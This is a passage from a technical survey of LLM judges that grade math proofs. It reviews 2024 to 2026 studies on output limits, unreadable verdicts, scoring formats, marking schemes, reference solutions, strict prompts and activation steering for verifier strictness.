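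The effects of output limits can also be mistaken for other problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running and testing such models, reports an implausibly low early score of 0.272 for a Qwen model in a test of output formats, caused by truncated thinking. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a cybersecurity test with an output limit of five tokens, below the provider's minimum of 16. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and the scoring program took answer letters from the error messages, which gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

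Math graders have particular reason to check the limit, because a step-by-step evaluation of a long proof can easily run to thousands of tokens.

### What happens to unreadable verdicts

How a grading program handles responses it cannot read can change the score more than a better prompt would. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a judge grades 100 flawed and 100 correct solutions. Of the flawed ones, it rejects 56, accepts 14 and gives an unreadable verdict on 30. Of the correct ones, it accepts 81, rejects 9 and gives an unreadable verdict on 10.

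| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 90% |
| Count them as errors | 56% | 81% |
| Record them as "incorrect" | 86% | 81% |
| Record them as "correct" | 56% | 91% |

All four rows describe the same 200 responses. Dropping the unreadable responses makes the judge look good on both kinds of solution. Recording them as "incorrect" makes the judge look strict and raises its accuracy on flawed solutions to 86%, although it missed or failed to grade 44 of the flawed solutions.

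Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case of a benchmark dropping unreadable answers from the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions about the causes of software weaknesses, and both were right. The benchmark's scoring rule gave it 100% because it counted only those two answers, whereas counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

The safety study with the curly-brace routine takes the opposite approach and scores an unreadable judgment as a failure. That is a cautious default for a safety test, but in grading, the same rule would fail a student's correct solution because the grader left out a bracket.

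The bias is smaller if unreadable verdicts are spread evenly over the solutions. Ayyagari did not find them concentrated on any identifiable group of prompts. Math grading may well differ, since a judge probably writes more about long or flawed solutions and so reaches the limit more often on them. It is safest to store "unreadable" as a separate outcome, report how often it occurs on each kind of solution, and send those cases to a person or another run.

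### How much a scale can express

However readable it is, a verdict can distinguish only as many cases as its scale has values, and judges don't use every value on a fine scale. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 chat responses using five scoring formats. In three of the formats, judges score one response at a time, as in most math grading.

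The resolution of a scale can be measured by how often its scores tie. If a share pₖ of the scores falls on level k, two randomly chosen responses tie with probability Σ pₖ², and 1 / Σ pₖ² is the effective number of levels. For example, if a math judge on a scale from 0 to 7 gives 7 points to 50% of solutions, 0 to 30%, 1 to 10% and 6 to 10%, the tie probability is 0.36. The eight-level scale then produces ties as often as a scale with about 2.8 equally used levels.

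| Format | Probability of a tie | Effective levels | Questions with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on the longest scale, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. By a second measure, which gives more weight to rarely used values, the judges effectively used up to 12.4 levels.

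Across the 15 combinations of judge and format, the format accounted for 97.0% of the variance in the tie probability and the judge for 0.4%. For the number of distinct scores, the format accounted for 99.1% and the judge for 0.2%. Gondara and colleagues acknowledge that the format's effect is partly unavoidable, because a two-level scale produces ties at least half of the time. The choice of judge mattered much more for agreement with reference scores from GPT-4, mainly because one of the three judges agreed less than the others.

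Kendall's τ-b, a common rank correlation, can understate the problem with ties. Suppose the right order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Its τ-b is about 0.82, but anyone who uses its verdicts to pick the best solution will choose b instead of a half of the time. A stricter version, τ-a, gives 0.67.

The finer scales agreed better with the reference scores, but Gondara and colleagues detected no difference between formats in the quality of the models they trained on the selected responses. For math, a pass/fail decision needs only two levels, and a 100-point scale is unlikely to add much to a seven-point marking scheme. The judges in this experiment had to give the score without any reasoning, so a judge that adds up points from a marking scheme may spread its scores differently.

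### Why the format can change the judgment

Changing the scale can also appear to change the judge's verdict. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is the midpoint, but they do if a grading program treats 3 as a pass.

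To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues traced how the rating forms inside five open models. They built pairs of equally long prompts that should receive opposite ratings. For each connection between two components of a model, they multiplied the difference in the sending component's activity between the two prompts by the receiving component's gradient. The gradient measures how strongly a small change at the receiving component would affect the expected rating. The connections with the largest products form a "circuit". In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the two ratings.

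They then traced a second circuit on the same material, with the model giving a categorical label such as yes or no instead of a 1–5 rating. The two circuits shared a set of components in the middle and late layers, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator. Each circuit also had components of its own, mostly in the last layers. On this account, the shared components compute a judgment and the format-specific ones turn it into a word or number, sometimes inaccurately.

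In the most direct test, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activity during a prompt that produced a high rating, then copied it into a categorical prompt that would otherwise have produced a negative answer. If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should flip. With Qwen2.5-7B, it flipped in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. With Gemma-3-27B, it flipped in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but 0.7% on a task with three possible labels.

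More than half of the answers flipped in only 7 of the 24 reported combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific stages. They support this with experiments that change the rating by adjusting a single direction in the shared components, but acknowledge that a failed transplant could mean that the shared components' activity depends on the format. Their explanation is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B and more tentative for the other models.

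The method requires reading and overwriting a model's internal activity, which outside researchers can do only with open-weight models. The five models tested have 7 to 27 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was math grading. The models also gave their ratings without writing an analysis. When a judge has already written "the identity in step 2 is false", that text leaves less of the verdict to be determined in the last layers, so the effect may be weaker. Comparing a pass rate from one prompt with points from another is still risky, even with the same judge.

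### Do required formats harm reasoning?

A format can affect the judge through the order of the fields or through the syntax. A JSON parser ignores the order of the fields, but the judge writes them one after another, so the analysis field should come before the verdict field. Researchers disagree about whether brackets, quotation marks and field names also interfere with the reasoning, and nearly all of the evidence comes from models solving problems rather than grading solutions.

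In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to produce structured output. Will Kurt reran the comparison on the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results. He argued that the paper's prompts for free and structured responses were not equivalent.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in plain text and three machine-readable formats: JSON, XML and YAML. Their prompts were matched, with a reasoning field and an answer field in every version. They report no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. On grade-school math problems, accuracy was 95.4% in plain text and 95.1% in JSON.

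The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each tested at two significance levels. At the 5% level, 2 of the 24 showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. This supports the conclusion that GPT-4o was largely unaffected, but the math test could have missed small losses because it had only 200 problems and GPT-4o solved nearly all of them. OpenAI's o3 was also resilient, while small models were more sensitive.

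Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. These are some of their results on 500 competition problems, with the models' thinking modes off:

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when the prompt requests JSON | Change when a schema also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 points | −22.8 points |
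| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9% | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that requesting a format causes most of the loss. Across all their tasks and formats, the request lowered the open models' scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. For JSON on the math problems, however, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points from the request and another 4.3 from enforcement, so enforcement contributed substantially there. Recent closed models lost almost nothing with JSON.

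Other results from 2026 point to a different cause. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing the format lowered it by 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.2 on Qwen3 8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcement should do no harm when the prompt already describes the required format, because it removes only invalid responses. In its experiments, enforced output did better than unenforced output in the same format, although reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely. The theoretical argument is weak in one respect, because enforcement works one token at a time, as Lee and colleagues note, and can therefore lead a model into a valid beginning that it would rarely have completed on its own.

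Researchers disagree mostly about where the loss occurs. They more often agree that weaker models lose the most accuracy and that reasoning before formatting helps. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku scored 80.7% with a detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. When weaker models reasoned first and formatted afterward, they regained 80% to 87% of the accuracy they had lost. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by having the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call.

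It is therefore probably safer for a small open judge to write a free-text evaluation, followed by a short JSON object containing only the verdict and the step number. This also keeps formulas, with their backslashes and braces, out of the JSON. A strong closed model can probably write the whole report as JSON without grading any worse, but a trial on a few dozen human-graded solutions would be a better guide than the results on problem solving.

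## Reference solutions and marking schemes

A judge given only a problem and a student's proof has to work out what a correct proof would need. If it can't solve the problem, it has little basis for measuring the student's progress. A reference solution can help, but only a marking scheme settles how many points each part is worth. Without one, two good mathematicians could reasonably give the same lemma one point or three.

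Reference solutions and marking schemes usually follow one method, but students often find another. A judge that checks for the steps of the reference solution may mark down a valid proof for lacking them.

### Mapping a different proof to the scheme

Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. The reference solution factors the expression as the product of three consecutive integers. A student uses induction instead. The claim holds for n = 0, and going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6. For negative integers, the student notes that changing the sign of n only changes the sign of the result.

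| Checkpoint in the scheme | Points | Matching part of the induction proof |
|---|---|---|
| Writes n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1) | 2 | Shows that each step adds 3n(n + 1) |
| Shows that the product is even | 2 | One of n and n + 1 is even |
| Shows that the product is divisible by 3 | 2 | The added amount has a factor of 3 |
| Concludes that 6 divides the product | 1 | Three times an even number is a multiple of 6 |

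The induction proof deserves all seven points. A judge that reads the scheme literally would withhold the first two, and perhaps the next four, because the product in those checkpoints never appears in the student's work. To grade the proof fairly, the judge has to identify the purpose of each checkpoint and decide whether the student's argument achieves it.

Even a good mapping doesn't cover every error. If the student forgets the negative integers, the proof covers only half of the claim, but the scheme has no deduction for this because that error can't occur in the factoring proof. The judge then has to set a penalty itself, and the penalty may change from one run to the next.

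Real marking schemes anticipate some alternative proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Students earn its last two points by proving a lemma about polynomials with two consecutive zero coefficients, using either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. If a student solved the problem without the lemma, a judge would still need to map the argument to the scheme.

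Partial solutions are harder to match to a marking scheme than complete proofs. Experts who reviewed model-written schemes noticed that the points usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one contest problem, the official scheme instead based points on the strength of the bound a student proved. A student who proved a weaker bound by another method would earn points under the official scheme but perhaps none under the model's.

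### What each document adds

Ma and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of these conditions. Their dataset, ProofBench (unrelated to ProcessBench), has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, listing checkpoints, observations that earn no points, and deductions. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

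Three experts then scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, with instructions to use the scheme as a guide and to credit valid alternatives. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. The experts could also consult a model's judgment while grading, which may have brought their scores closer to the judges' scores.

The table gives the mean absolute error and the bias for each condition. The mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the judge's score and the experts' score. The bias is positive when the judge's scores are too high on average.

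| Judge | Neither document | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
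| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six judges graded too generously. The marking scheme reduced every judge's error more than the reference solution did. The difference was clearest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error barely fell with the reference solution but fell by more than half with the scheme. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so this pattern is more likely than the exact numbers to hold for current judges.

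The documents lowered o3's scores by an average of 1.7 points on proofs that the experts scored from 0 to 2, but raised them by 0.8 points on proofs scored from 5 to 7. They also lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points on problems that o3 had failed to solve itself. This fits the idea that a judge that can't solve a problem has trouble telling how much of it a proof has solved. For one Putnam problem, o3 called a proof essentially correct without the documents and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point.

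Part of the benefit comes from using the same scheme as the experts. Ma and colleagues replaced the original schemes with new ones, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the same prompt or by o3. The o3 judge's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 and 1.20. With the reference solution alone it was 1.33, so the new schemes kept only a third to a half of the original gain. Gemini had written the original schemes too, so they probably weren't much better as mathematics, but they were the ones the experts had when grading. A teacher who wants a judge to reproduce a department's grading should therefore supply the department's own scheme, even if a model could write one that looks just as good.

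### Strict and advisory wording

The prompt should also state how closely the judge must follow the scheme. Ma and colleagues tested three sets of instructions, each with both the reference solution and the marking scheme in the prompt. The flexible prompt describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script", puts mathematical validity first and instructs the judge to map other methods to equivalent checkpoints. The strict prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme when assigning points. The basic prompt is much shorter but also describes the scheme as guidance.

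| Judge | Wording | Mean absolute error | Bias | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ-b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| | Strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| | Basic | 1.04 | +0.17 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| | Strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| | Basic | 1.42 | +0.83 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| | Strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
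| | Basic | 1.36 | +0.72 | 0.44 |

Compared with the flexible prompt, strict wording lowered the average score of all three judges by 0.30 to 0.37 points. This helped the two that had been too generous and hurt o3, which had not. Ma and colleagues conclude that the strongest judge can apply a scheme flexibly while weaker ones need firmer instructions, but the similar drop across all three judges is a simpler explanation. If strict wording had made the weaker judges better at applying the scheme, they should also have ranked the proofs better, but their rank agreement fell. However, rank agreement is a noisy measure with only three proofs per problem.

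Strict wording therefore mostly trades undeserved points for wrongly withheld ones. Some of the withheld points probably belong to valid proofs by other methods, but the results don't report those proofs separately, so we can't tell how many. Ma and colleagues describe the strict prompt as penalizing any deviation from the scheme, but the printed text contains no such penalty and even notes that other solutions may be valid. A prompt that did penalize deviations could do more harm.

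The wording also complicates the earlier comparison between the scheme alone and both documents. The scheme-only prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme exactly, while the main prompt with both documents is the flexible one. The fairer comparison uses strict wording on both sides:

| Judge | Scheme only, strict | Both documents, strict | Both documents, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
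| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

Under strict wording, the reference solution didn't reduce the error of any of the three judges. The small advantage o3 got from having both documents may well have come from the flexible instructions. These differences are all small compared with the uncertainty, which is about ±0.12 points for o3 and more for the others. They don't prove that the reference is useless, but they suggest that someone with time to prepare only one document should write the marking scheme.

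Advisory wording did not prevent errors in either direction. Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, combines several o3 runs with the flexible prompt. They studied by hand 50 cases in which it gave at least two points too many or too few. Some proofs got too much credit because their layout resembled the marking scheme, although their central claim was false. In one, a false claim that a certain expression is never negative invalidated the argument, but the grader treated the claim as merely lacking a justification.

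Other solutions got too little credit. One began with incorrect equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. The experts graded the final version, but the grader also penalized the abandoned attempt. In another, a mislabelled point led the grader to treat a long chain of correct geometry as unproven. The grader also sometimes penalized the same flaw twice, first by withholding the points for a checkpoint and then by applying a deduction. A prompt can address the problems of abandoned attempts and double penalties by stating that only the best complete attempt counts and that each flaw is penalized only once.

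### When the prompt matters more than the scheme

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that the general wording of the prompt mattered far more than the marking scheme in pass/fail grading. They used a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to judge 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. They took one prompt from ProcessBench, one from the Open Proof Corpus (a large collection of graded proofs) and one from a system that had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve olympiad problems. Each verdict was the majority of five runs.

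In the table, precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepted. The last column follows from these two figures.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Flawed proofs accepted for each correct proof in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 18.3% | 99.9% | 4.5 |
| Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | 100.0% | 3.4 |
| Open Proof Corpus, with a scheme | 24.5% | 99.9% | 3.1 |
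| Olympiad system | 57.6% | 87.1% | 0.6 |

Adding a marking scheme evidently does little to make a judge stricter if it accepts nearly everything. Adding one to the Open Proof Corpus prompt removed about 8% of the false acceptances. Switching to the olympiad system's prompt, without a scheme, removed about 81% of them but led the judge to reject 13% of the correct proofs.

In a second test, made of hard problems with numerical answers, the scheme was just the correct answer, so the judge only had to compare two numbers. The scheme appeared much more useful there, raising precision from 60% to 92%.

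Mahdavi and colleagues also trained the model on human verdicts. The trained judge's F1 score, calculated from precision and recall as defined above, was 68.8 without a marking scheme and 73.4 with one at test time. When the training prompts also contained schemes, the score with a scheme at test time fell to 56.7. A judge trained with schemes may learn to rely on them and check the mathematics less closely, though the experiment doesn't test this.

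The two studies had different results on whether a marking scheme helps a judge pick the best of several proofs. Both used the same 29 problems with 16 proofs each. Ma and colleagues' judge chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points, where always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and it did significantly worse without the reference solution and marking scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B did not benefit from a reference solution or a scheme, and that Qwen3-235B did worse with them.

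Their judges differed, and Mahdavi and colleagues averaged 32 gradings of each proof. The task may also matter, because picking the best proof only requires ranking proofs of the same problem correctly. If a marking scheme mainly corrects overly generous grading, it helps less here than when the score itself matters. With 29 problems, one different choice also changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

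### Building a scheme from several solutions

The workflow in *RefGrader* deals with alternative methods before the grading starts. It uses many reference solutions to each problem, collected from an online forum, and makes five calls to the model:

1. It groups the reference solutions by method.
2. It finds the group most similar to the student's proof.
3. It divides a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
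4. It distributes seven points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the student's proof, including contradictions with the reference, and awards the points.

For the divisibility problem, an induction proof would be graded with a scheme for induction, which would presumably include the base case. This removes most of the mapping if someone has already published a solution by the same method. The check for contradictions in the last call is also fairer than a check for missing steps, because a valid alternative proof may omit every step of the reference but can't contradict any of them. The judge still has to recognize when the two proofs use the same letter for different things.

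The workflow's baseline, a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro with no reference, was weak. On a sample of 2025 olympiad solutions that left out most of those that experts had scored 0, its mean absolute error was 2.32 points. Giving every solution the average grade would have produced an error of about 1.87. The model's scores correlated with the experts' (0.67), but it gave too many points to solutions that deserved between 0 and 4.

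The workflows did better than this, but the extra stages alone don't seem to explain why. Ma and colleagues tried a two-step version in which the judge first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its errors, then assigns a score. This lowered o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Both steps used an existing marking scheme, so the first step added no information about how much each part of the problem was worth.

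### Can a reference mislead the judge?

The strongest evidence that it can comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), which tested judges with and without a reference solution and marking scheme on 48 solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. The researchers made these by inserting errors into correct solutions, such as an unproved claim or a misapplied theorem, that should lose a certain number of points. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%, with an average difference of 0.62 points.

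The table shows single gradings, averaged over repeated runs.

| Judge | Error without the documents | Error with both | Bias without | Bias with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 1.70 | 1.36 | −0.87 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 2.15 | 1.38 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.06 | 1.62 | +1.57 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.77 | 1.92 | −0.14 | +1.46 |
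| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 | 2.28 | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 2.14 | 3.10 | +0.80 | +3.06 |

Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 model configurations with and without the documents. With the documents, nine made smaller errors and five made larger ones. Thirteen of the 14 also gave higher scores with the documents, the opposite of what happened in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

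Ospanov and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared disagreements between two graders with those expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

The two experts reached 0.76. The best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 0.63 with the documents, below the 0.70 that educational testers often treat as acceptable. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and 48 solutions to six problems are too few to rank judges with similar scores.

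In one extreme case, a solution set up its central graph incorrectly, which invalidated everything after it, and the experts gave it 0. Over 16 runs, Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 points without the documents and 7 points every time with them. When GPT-5 mini graded another solution to the same problem with the scheme, it identified the graph as wrong but still gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to it. Ospanov and colleagues chose these cases for their large gaps, the largest they found, so the cases illustrate how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate its frequency.

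Their explanation is that a weak judge checks each line of the scheme separately. It awards the points for using Hall's theorem without checking whether the theorem still applies after the student's earlier mistake. Without a scheme, the judge has to score the proof as a whole, which makes a fatal flaw harder to ignore.

The prompt may contribute to this. Ospanov and colleagues' default template comes from MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions and used human judges to grade the 2025 olympiad solutions. The template requires the judge to follow the scheme and to return points and a reason for each category. It also includes a sample solution with its grading. If that sample earned full marks, a student's near-copy of it will look like it deserves full marks too.

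Two other templates produced similar inflation, so the layout can't be the whole cause. In single gradings, Kimi-K2.5 had a bias of +2.24 with the MathArena template, +2.14 with Ma and colleagues' strict prompt and +2.86 with the ProofAutoGrader prompt. ProofAutoGrader also had the largest typical error for all four models compared. It defines only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7, which suits some olympiad grading but makes it hard to match an expert who gives 3 or 4. Switching templates changed any one model's kappa by at most 0.12, while the best and worst models differed by about 0.4.

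The way Ospanov and colleagues made their solutions probably explains much of the conflict with Ma and colleagues. An edited reference solution matches the original almost everywhere, so comparing the two gives the judge many reasons to award points and only one or two to withhold them. A weak proof that a model wrote from scratch usually looks quite different from the reference, and the comparison exposes what is missing. Ospanov and colleagues' own results for two models, with thinking switched off, support this:

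| Judge | Solutions | Bias without the documents | Bias with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Edited USAMO solutions | +0.63 | +3.23 |
| | ProofBench | +1.98 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Edited USAMO solutions | −3.40 | +1.54 |
| | ProofBench | +1.04 | +0.41 |

The documents made both models more generous toward the edited solutions and less generous toward the independently written ones. The two sets also differ in difficulty and grade distribution, so resemblance to the reference may not be the only reason. Teachers still have reason to be careful with students who have seen a model answer and reproduce it with a gap, because their work resembles the edited solutions. The study provides less evidence about valid alternative methods, since every solution in it began as the reference.

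A marking scheme can prevent some of this inflation by stating how its checkpoints depend on one another. Ma and colleagues' USAMO scheme, for example, limits a proof to 5 points if the main lemma is flawed. According to Ospanov and colleagues, MathArena's schemes for the 2026 USAMO also include deductions that apply to the whole proof. For the graph problem, a line stating that the Hall's theorem points require a correct graph would have addressed GPT-5 mini's mistake.

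Ospanov and colleagues propose a remedy that takes more computation. Their MABGrader has the grading model write the best defence it can of each score from 0 to 7. The model then rates how well the defences hold up, and a bandit algorithm (a standard way of dividing a limited number of trials among several options) chooses which one to rate next. Compared with a majority vote, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro Preview's bias from +1.38 to +0.34 and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. It hardly changed kappa for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not been too generous before. When two grades tie, the system chooses the lower one, so some of the improvement may come from added strictness.

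Giving the judge a correct solution sometimes neither helps nor misleads it. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs of the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems they had tried, all seriously flawed and written by a weaker model. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, and adding a correct solution to the prompt didn't fix this. Every acceptance was therefore a mistake, which is why Mahdavi and colleagues recommend human checks wherever correct solutions are rare.

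## Why judges accept wrong steps and reject right ones

GPT-5's seven mistakes on those USAMO proofs were all false acceptances. A judge that has to find the first error can also reject a correct solution or place the error at the wrong step, as it would by returning 1 for the cos 568° solution.

On flawed solutions, ProcessBench counts accepting the solution and flagging the wrong step equally as misses. A judge that scores 15% on these solutions may be accepting nearly all of them or flagging the wrong steps, and its accuracy on correct solutions is the best clue to which.

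### Asking for a stricter judge

The obvious remedy for a lenient judge is to tell it to be stricter. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, from May 2026, compares ProcessBench's basic prompt with a longer one that tells the judge to "be as critical as possible" and to check each paragraph by recalculation or reflection. These are the results on the MATH problems, with the models' thinking modes off:

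| Judge | Prompt | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Basic | 14.5% | 84.2% | 24.7 |
| | Critical | 18.0% | 58.4% | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 58.4% | 83.0% | 68.6 |
| | Critical | 66.8% | 85.0% | 74.8 |

With the critical prompt, the small model located about 21 more errors in this part of ProcessBench but also rejected about 105 more correct solutions, which few teachers would call an improvement. The ordinary average of its accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions fell from 49 to 38. Its balanced F1 still rose because F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which depends mostly on the lower one.

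Qwen3-8B improved on both correct and incorrect solutions, here and on the two olympiad-level sets. On GSM8K it located more errors but scored two points lower on correct solutions. The critical prompt tells the model to recalculate as well as to be severe, and recalculating helps only a model that calculates reliably. That may be why the larger model benefited, but the experiment didn't test the two instructions separately.

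The same prompt did not help Qwen3-8B on a harder benchmark, Hard2Verify, even with thinking on. With another prompt, which describes the judge as a "strict, reliable math grader", accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 12.8% to 18.0%, but accuracy on correct ones fell from 94.0% to 78.6%. The researchers concluded that such prompts are specific to a benchmark and don't transfer well. Anyone who borrows a strict prompt should therefore count its false rejections on their own material first.

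### A leaning that comes before the analysis

The same researchers read Qwen3-8B's failed gradings and found that the written analysis often seemed to justify a verdict the judge had already reached. In one case, the judge repeated and approved working that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, though the correct result is x + 59. In another, it called the result correct but faulted the solution for using a decimal approximation of √8.

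They suspected that the judge was already leaning toward "correct" or "incorrect" before it began the paragraph about a step. To test this, they looked at the judge's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. The experiment had four stages:

1. The judge graded 500 flawed solutions 16 times each. The researchers kept those that it had passed at least once and had also rejected at least once at the right step.
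2. In these gradings, they recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the judge discussed the wrong step.
3. They averaged the states that came before correct rejections and subtracted the average of those that came before false acceptances. The difference is a direction that points toward strictness. They used 500 correct solutions to find a direction toward leniency in the same way.
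4. While the judge graded new solutions, they pushed its state in one of these directions at every paragraph break.

For a state h, a direction d and a strength α, the new state is

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

where the rescaling keeps the state at its original length.

On the MATH problems, at their best settings, the strictness push cut false acceptances by 33.3% and the leniency push cut false rejections by 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. The judge's analysis changed along with its verdict. In the first example, the judge now calculated that −16 + 100 is 84 and arrived at x + 59.

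This is good evidence that the judge leans toward a verdict before it writes the paragraph, and that this leaning influences the paragraph, but it is weaker evidence that the paragraph has no effect on the verdict. By the time the judge reaches the break, it has processed the whole solution and written about the earlier steps, so the leaning may already reflect some checking. The push also changed the calculation, which may then have changed the verdict.

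Pushing the judge toward strictness on every solution brings back the trade-off, because it also produces more false rejections. The researchers' full method, VerifySteer, therefore adds a small network that uses the prompt's hidden states to estimate whether the solution is correct before the judge writes anything. The method then pushes the judge toward strictness if the solution looks wrong and toward leniency if it looks right. It makes no change at paragraph breaks where the hidden state already leans in the chosen direction.

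| Balanced F1 | Basic prompt | Critical prompt | Majority voting | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 20.9 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 65.9 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, Hard2Verify | 22.4 | 29.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 |

Voting used four runs on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify, and needed four to seven times as much computation as VerifySteer. Voting matched VerifySteer for Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench. The largest gain was for FARE-20B, a model fine-tuned for judging, whose score on Hard2Verify rose from 41.5 to 51.1.

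VerifySteer didn't fully repair the small model. With it, Qwen3-1.7B located 21.5% of the errors on the MATH problems and accepted 69.2% of the correct solutions. That acceptance rate was still 15 percentage points lower than with the basic prompt.

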